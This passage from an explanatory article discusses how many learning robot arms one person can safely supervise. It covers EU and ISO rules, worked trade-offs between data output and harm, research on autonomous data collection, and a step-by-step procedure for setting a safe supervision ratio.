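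### What the law requires

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance of driverless cars, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. European law is more specific about robots, but it doesn't set a ratio of robots to supervisors either.

The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027, covers autonomous mobile machinery, meaning mobile machines that can work without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function" that sends information to a supervisor and lets them remotely stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor must be able to see where the machine moves and works, directly or indirectly, for example through cameras. The machine must alert them to dangerous situations that need their intervention, and it must not be able to run while the supervisory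 function is off.

These requirements cover what the supervisor can see and do, but not how many machines they supervise. Someone with 20 robots on 20 screens might have a complete view of each robot but be looking at only one. The section also applies only to machines that move around, so it would cover wheeled robots like AutoRT's but not an arm bolted to a table. The regulation's general rules cover both kinds and usually require an emergency stop that people can see clearly and reach quickly. In the jug example, moving the button out of reach reduced protection more than adding a fourth robot did, so requiring a stop that people can reach quickly may improve safety more than a modest change in the ratio.

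ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, was published in a new edition in 2025. Its two parts cover the robot itself and the complete installation, including barriers, sensors and tools. A separate standard, ISO 13850, requires the emergency stop to be available at all times and to override the machine's other functions. The stop must supplement other safeguards, never replace them. A project that relied on an alert supervisor with a button instead of a barrier would violate that principle, however few robots each person supervised. Neither standard sets a supervision ratio, and both are voluntary unless a law, contract or employer makes them binding.

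Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The article specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, where at least two must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Many learned policies may fall outside Article 14. As passed in 2024, the Act treats AI in machinery as high-risk mainly when it performs a safety function and the product needs an outside assessment. A policy that picks up cups might not count as high-risk if the arm's stops run on separate conventional equipment. The Act originally applied these duties to AI in products from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year, so they do not yet bind the makers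 of such robots.

Research robots are partly exempt from both laws. The Machinery Regulation excludes machines specially designed and built for research, for temporary use in a laboratory. A home-made arm on a laboratory bench could qualify, but a commercial arm probably does not, and neither does a fleet that works in an office for two years. The AI Act excludes systems developed solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product goes on sale. The exclusion for pre-sale testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a company that tried out a future product among office workers could not rely on it.

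An employer running an exempt project still has the ordinary duty to protect its workers, which includes assessing the risks. The employer also has to decide for itself how many robots each person can supervise.

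## Trading data output against the chance to intervene

An employer choosing its own ratio has to weigh the data its robots collect against the harm they may do. Both depend on how many robots are running:

Useful data per hour = robots running × episodes per robot-hour × share worth keeping

Expected harm per hour = robots running × hazards per robot-hour × share not prevented × severity

Severity can be measured in any unit, such as money or hours of lost work. Giving a supervisor more robots usually raises the number running, which appears in both formulas. It also raises the share of hazards not prevented, because the supervisor checks each robot less often. Harm therefore tends to grow faster than data.

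### Three, five and eight arms per person

Most of the numbers come from the earlier queue and jug examples. Each arm runs for 8 minutes on average and then needs 2 minutes of help. A supervisor who looks at N arms in turn saves a fraction 3 ÷ N of the jugs that the arms push towards the edge of a table. Suppose also that a running arm makes 20 attempts an hour, half of them worth keeping, and starts pushing a jug off the table once every 10 hours.

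| Arms per person | Running on average | Useful episodes per hour | Share of jugs saved | Jugs broken per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.20 | 22 | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 3.20 | 32 | 60% | 12.8 |
| 8 | 3.88 | 39 | 37.5% | 24.2 |

Going from five arms to eight adds about 21% more data and 89% more broken jugs:

Data: 3.88 ÷ 3.20 = 1.21

Broken jugs: (3.88 × 62.5%) ÷ (3.20 × 40%) = 2.42 ÷ 1.28 = 1.89

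The gain in data is small because five arms already keep the supervisor busy for most of the shift. At 2 minutes per visit, a person can make at most 30 visits an hour, and each visit gives an arm another 8 minutes of running time. The limit is therefore 240 arm-minutes an hour, or four arms running on average, however many are on the floor. Eight arms reach 97% of this limit, but on average more than half of them are standing still.

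A project could also collect the same data at the lower ratio by taking longer. One supervisor would need 312 hours to gather 10,000 useful episodes with five arms and 258 hours with eight. Using eight arms saves 54 hours but breaks about 62 jugs instead of 40, so the supervisor saves about 2.4 hours for each extra broken jug. That may be worthwhile if the jugs are cheap and empty, but not if they hold boiling water and someone is standing nearby.

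The calculation assumes the supervisor looks at stopped arms as well as running ones. A supervisor who skipped the stopped arms would miss about half as many jugs with either five or eight arms, but going from five to eight would still increase the number of missed jugs by about 90%.

A more serious problem is that the table's figures are for a supervisor who can watch the other arms while helping one. If the supervisor sees nothing else while helping, they save about 62% of jugs with three arms, 19% with five and 2% with eight. About 8, 26 and 38 jugs then break per 100 hours. Going from five arms to eight now adds only 45% more breakages, because the supervisor was already saving few jugs with five. Real results would probably fall between the two sets of figures, since a person bent over one arm may still notice a large movement nearby.

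### Making the same ratio safer

A project can change other things besides the ratio. The next table shows these changes one at a time, again assuming that the supervisor can watch while helping.

| Arrangement | Useful episodes per hour | Jugs broken per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Five arms, no change | 32 | 12.8 |
| Eight arms, no change | 39 | 24.2 |
| Five arms at half speed | 21 | 0 |
| Eight arms at half speed | 31 | 9.6 |
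| Eight arms, with a sensor that stops 80% of the pushes | 35 | 4.3 |
| Eight arms, only three of them near jugs | 39 | 0 |

At half speed, each attempt takes twice as long and a jug takes 20 seconds to fall instead of 10. If the arms need help and push jugs equally often per attempt, they run for 16 minutes between stops and start a push once every 20 hours. With eight slow arms, about 6.1 run on average, and they start about 31 pushes per 100 hours. The supervisor still needs 2 seconds to stop an arm, which leaves 18 seconds to notice a push. The supervisor therefore saves (18 + 4) ÷ (4 × 8), or 69%, of the jugs and loses about 9.6. Five slow arms lose no jugs, but they collect slightly less data than three arms at full speed, which also lose none. Slowing the arms all the time makes collisions gentler, but it sacrifices a lot of data to let one person cover more arms. Slowing them only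 near people and fragile objects should sacrifice less.

Eight arms with the sensor collect more data and break fewer jugs than five arms without it, even if the sensor also causes one false stop per running hour and each false stop needs a 2-minute visit. The eight arms would break only about 7 jugs per 100 hours if the supervisor never watched them. However, this advantage depends entirely on the 80% figure, and the sensor does not protect against other hazards.

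Safer objects make accidents less severe but not less frequent. Eight arms would still knock over 24 empty plastic jugs in 100 hours, but someone would only have to pick them up. But a policy trained on light plastic may handle a full glass jug badly. Safe objects can still be varied. Ahn and colleagues gathered over 100 objects, such as plastic toys and soda cans, and scattered some of them around the buildings, swapping them daily.

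Running fewer risky tasks at once can also help. If only three of the eight arms work near jugs and the others handle foam blocks, the supervisor can watch those three and save every jug. The arms produce as much data as before, but only three-eighths of it involves jugs, so the jug data takes longer to collect. The arrangement also fails if one of the unwatched arms turns out to be dangerous.

The last option is to separate helping from watching. Five arms break 26 jugs per 100 hours if their supervisor cannot watch while helping. Adding a second person who only watches cuts this to 12.8 but adds no data. The second person could instead supervise another five arms, which would double both the data and the breakages. People who judge a project only by its output will always choose the extra arms.

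The figures above are invented, and measured effects on collection speed are harder to find. Ahn and colleagues don't report how much their safeguards slowed collection. In Olsen and Wood's simulations, robots slowed to a fifth of their top speed still covered a little over half as much ground as at top speed.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* replayed a day's records from its 96-robot run to estimate how much data the fleet would have lost if every fault had stopped all the robots. In the actual run, the others kept working when one had a fault. With fleet-wide stops of 2, 5 and 10 minutes, the fleet would have collected 92%, 86% and 74% as many episodes. These were equipment faults, but a safety stop would interrupt work in much the same way. It is therefore worth designing stops that halt only the robot in danger, except where someone has walked into a space that several robots share.

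### The case for more robots per person

People who favour high ratios of robots to supervisors start from the amount of human time that data collection takes. Zhang and Shah (2026) point out in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* that data from human experts grows only in proportion to the hours the experts put in. Robots that practise by themselves do not have this limit, and several recent projects have found that their practice produces good training data.

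When Zhang and Shah's robot starts a task, an AI model that understands images and text draws a suitable path over the camera image. At each step, the software picks whichever of five possible movements follows that path most closely. Training on the successful attempts raised success by an average of 10% in simulation, and on real robots it helped about as much as training on expert demonstrations.

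*REVOLVE* (2026) compares automated data collection, in which people had to step in only for rare anomalies, with teleoperation on four real tasks. After five rounds of training, policies trained on the automated data succeeded 58.5% of the time, compared with 45% for those trained on teleoperated data. The automated policies had started ahead, at 40% against 33%, so only about half of the final gap came from the later rounds. *REVOLVE* suggests that the automated data was more consistent because human operators differ in how they move the robot.

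Ghasemipour and colleagues had one person supervise three or four tabletop robots that pushed blocks, resetting a station only when a block fell off the table or the blocks had gone unshuffled for five minutes. Practice episodes amounting to about 3% of the full demonstration dataset raised success from 62–63% to 87–88%. A policy that started with a fifth of the demonstrations and then practised did far better than one trained on four-fifths of them without practice. The worst routine event was a falling block, so the ratio of three or four robots per person is weak evidence about more dangerous work.

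Practice can also improve things that demonstrations don't. *π*0.6* (2025) describes a model that learned to fold T-shirts and shorts from its own attempts. People labelled the results and reset the scenes but made no corrections. After two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots, the model folded 50% more items per hour. Even expert operators cannot easily correct subtle aspects of a task such as overall speed, according to the paper.

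*Learning from Fleet Experience* provides the best evidence for large fleets. Each robot practised for the same length of time, so a larger fleet collected more data. The phone-packaging policy succeeded in 86.7% of trials after training with 16 robots and in 98.3% after training with 96 robots. The final policies also outperformed six human teleoperators on all five tasks, by an average of 16.7 percentage points. Policies trained only on human demonstrations might never have reached that level.

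This is a strong case for collecting more autonomous data, but a weaker one for assigning more robots to each person. A company could run 96 robots with 12 supervisors or with 32. The policy would learn equally well from the same episodes either way, but 32 supervisors would cost more in wages and could watch each robot more closely.

### When more episodes add little

The first formula counts only episodes worth keeping, which can be a small share of the total. In AutoRT, most of the robots' autonomous attempts failed. To check that the project's data was useful, Ahn and colleagues trained an existing policy on it. The policy then picked up objects from different heights in 3 of 24 attempts, up from 0, and wiped successfully in 3 of 10, up from 1. With only the teleoperated data, the scores were 0 of 24 and 2 of 10. The autonomous episodes may therefore have helped, but the tests were too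 small to show how much, and the gains were modest for a project of 77,000 episodes.

Mirchandani and colleagues give the most direct argument against relying on autonomous data. They collected it for over 100 hours and tested it on two real tasks and five simulated ones. Adding the robots' successful attempts to the human demonstrations usually raised success rates by at most 10–20 percentage points before levelling off. A few more human demonstrations generally helped more than even ten times as much autonomous data. Demonstrations that began where the robot had previously failed helped most.

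A likely reason is that successful attempts mostly show the policy what it can already do. *Physical AI*, the survey that recommends detailed episode records, similarly describes autonomous collection as actively sampling possible experiences rather than endlessly repeating the current policy. Even *Learning from Fleet Experience* supports this. Its method trains more heavily on successful episodes that resemble the moments before a failure. Without this selection, the policy's success rate in a test with 16 robots fell from 79.2% to 64.2%.

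Failed episodes can be useful too, if the training method can learn from them. *Learning While Deploying* used successes, failures and human corrections from 16 robots over four hours. On long tasks such as making tea, its policy averaged a score of 0.91, against 0.73 for a method that used only successful episodes. The scores include partial credit, so they are not success rates. The two methods also differed in other ways, so the failed episodes may not account for the whole gap.

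These results don't necessarily contradict each other. Mirchandani and colleagues trained each policy from scratch on a single task, and they say large-scale pretraining might change the outcome. The later projects mostly started from models pretrained on a great deal of other data, and several used better ways of choosing or weighting episodes. The newer evidence therefore deserves more weight for projects that use pretrained models. A project that trains a small policy from scratch should expect results closer to those of Mirchandani and colleagues.

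The best ratio depends heavily on how much an autonomous episode is worth compared with a demonstration. In the invented example, a supervisor with five arms produces 32 useful autonomous episodes an hour. They could instead teleoperate one arm and produce about 20 demonstrations an hour, ignoring resets. Supervising is the better use of their time if an autonomous episode is worth more than 20 ÷ 32, or about 63%, of a demonstration. If it is worth only a tenth, an hour of supervising yields the equivalent of about three demonstrations, and adding arms cannot raise this above four. The project would then do better to move people back to teleoperation, or to choose episodes better, than to give each supervisor more robots.

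### Why severe harm needs a cap

Multiplying hazards by severity works reasonably well for broken jugs, because they are frequent and money can replace them. It works badly for rare injuries. Suppose that on one floor each running arm breaks a jug every 10 hours, and each breakage costs half an hour of work. On another floor nothing breaks, but someone suffers a serious injury once every 100,000 robot-hours, and the project counts an injury as 5,000 hours of work:

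Jugs: 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.05 hours lost per robot-hour

Injuries: 5,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.05 hours lost per robot-hour

A fleet of 96 robots working eight hours a day for 250 days a year would injure about two people annually on the second floor and only break a lot of jugs on the first, yet this measure rates the two floors as equally harmful. Under the average, enough extra data can also outweigh any injury. The people who benefit from the data are usually not the ones at risk, especially in an office where visitors walk past the robots.

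The project avoids this problem by first setting a maximum rate of serious harm and ruling out every arrangement that exceeds it, however productive. It then compares the remaining arrangements by their data output, wages and minor damage.

A cap above zero still accepts some injuries in exchange for data, and the only way to guarantee zero is to leave the robots switched off. But a cap makes the project decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, so nobody can raise the limit a little each time a deadline approaches. Preferably, someone outside the data team makes that decision.

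A cap is also hard to verify. By the statistical rule used earlier, the 96-robot fleet would have to operate for more than 150 years without a serious injury before anyone could conclude that such injuries happen less than once in 10 million robot-hours. Confidence in the fleet's safety therefore has to come from barriers, speed and force limits, and harmless objects, because engineers can test their effects directly. The supervisor is an additional protection.

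### A procedure for setting the ratio

The first step is to list what each robot could do to people, objects and itself, and to estimate the intervention window for each hazard. The list should cover everything within the robot's reach, including things unrelated to its task. The following example is for a hypothetical floor of robot arms.

| Hazard | Intervention window | Protection |
|---|---|---|
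| Arm swings into a shelf | 0.6 seconds | Workspace limit |
| Arm hits someone who reaches in | Under 1 second | Barrier that stops the arm when opened |
| Arm pushes a jug off the table | 10 seconds | Supervisor, or a raised edge on the table |
| Gripper wears through a cable | Weeks | Regular inspection |

The second step is to remove every hazard that a person could not stop in time, even while watching only that robot. The supervisor in the earlier collision example needed one second to react, so the first two hazards in the table need automatic or physical protection. If the project can't provide it, the robot should not do the task, no matter how few robots each person supervises. Cable wear should be handled through scheduled maintenance.

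The hazards that remain determine how many robots one person can watch. With the jugs on the table and a supervisor who can watch while helping, the limit is three arms. Raised table edges would remove the hazard from the jugs, and if nothing else on the list depended on the supervisor, workload would set the limit instead. A project should look for such changes before it accepts a low ratio of robots to supervisors or a high accident rate, because raising the table edges costs less than hiring a second supervisor.

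The third step is to measure neglect time and interaction time on the real floor, with the real staff, and calculate how busy each supervisor would be. In the queue example, keeping the supervisor busy for less than 70% of the shift limited the team to four arms. The number of arms per supervisor should be the lower of the workload limit and the watching limit, which is three with the jugs in place and four without.

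The fourth step is to test that ratio with staged faults. These should come without warning and cover every hazard the supervisor is responsible for. Some should occur while the supervisor is helping another robot, and some near the end of the shift. If supervisors stop all of 30 staged hazards in time, the project can be 95% confident that they would catch at least about 90% under the same conditions. If they miss several, the project should reduce the ratio, separate helping from watching, or remove the hazard, then test again.

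The last step is to lower the ratio whenever the policy or task changes, and to raise it only after repeating the measurements and staged faults. This is fairly easy for a project that trains in rounds. *π*0.6* collected hundreds of attempts before retraining, so a team working that way could run each new policy at a low ratio for its first few hours. This is much harder in a system like *Learning While Deploying*, which sent a new policy to its robots every 50 training steps.

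Updating less often would leave more time to check each version and may not reduce success much. In a test with 16 robots, *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports 86.7% success with an update every 500 training steps and 80.0% with one every 1,500. With 120 trials each, that difference could be due to chance. The fastest schedule, an update every 100 steps, gave only 75.0%.

A project that can't pause its updates should set the number of robots per supervisor for the worst policy version it could plausibly receive. It should also keep a tested version ready, so that the supervisor can switch every robot back to it if several start to misbehave together.
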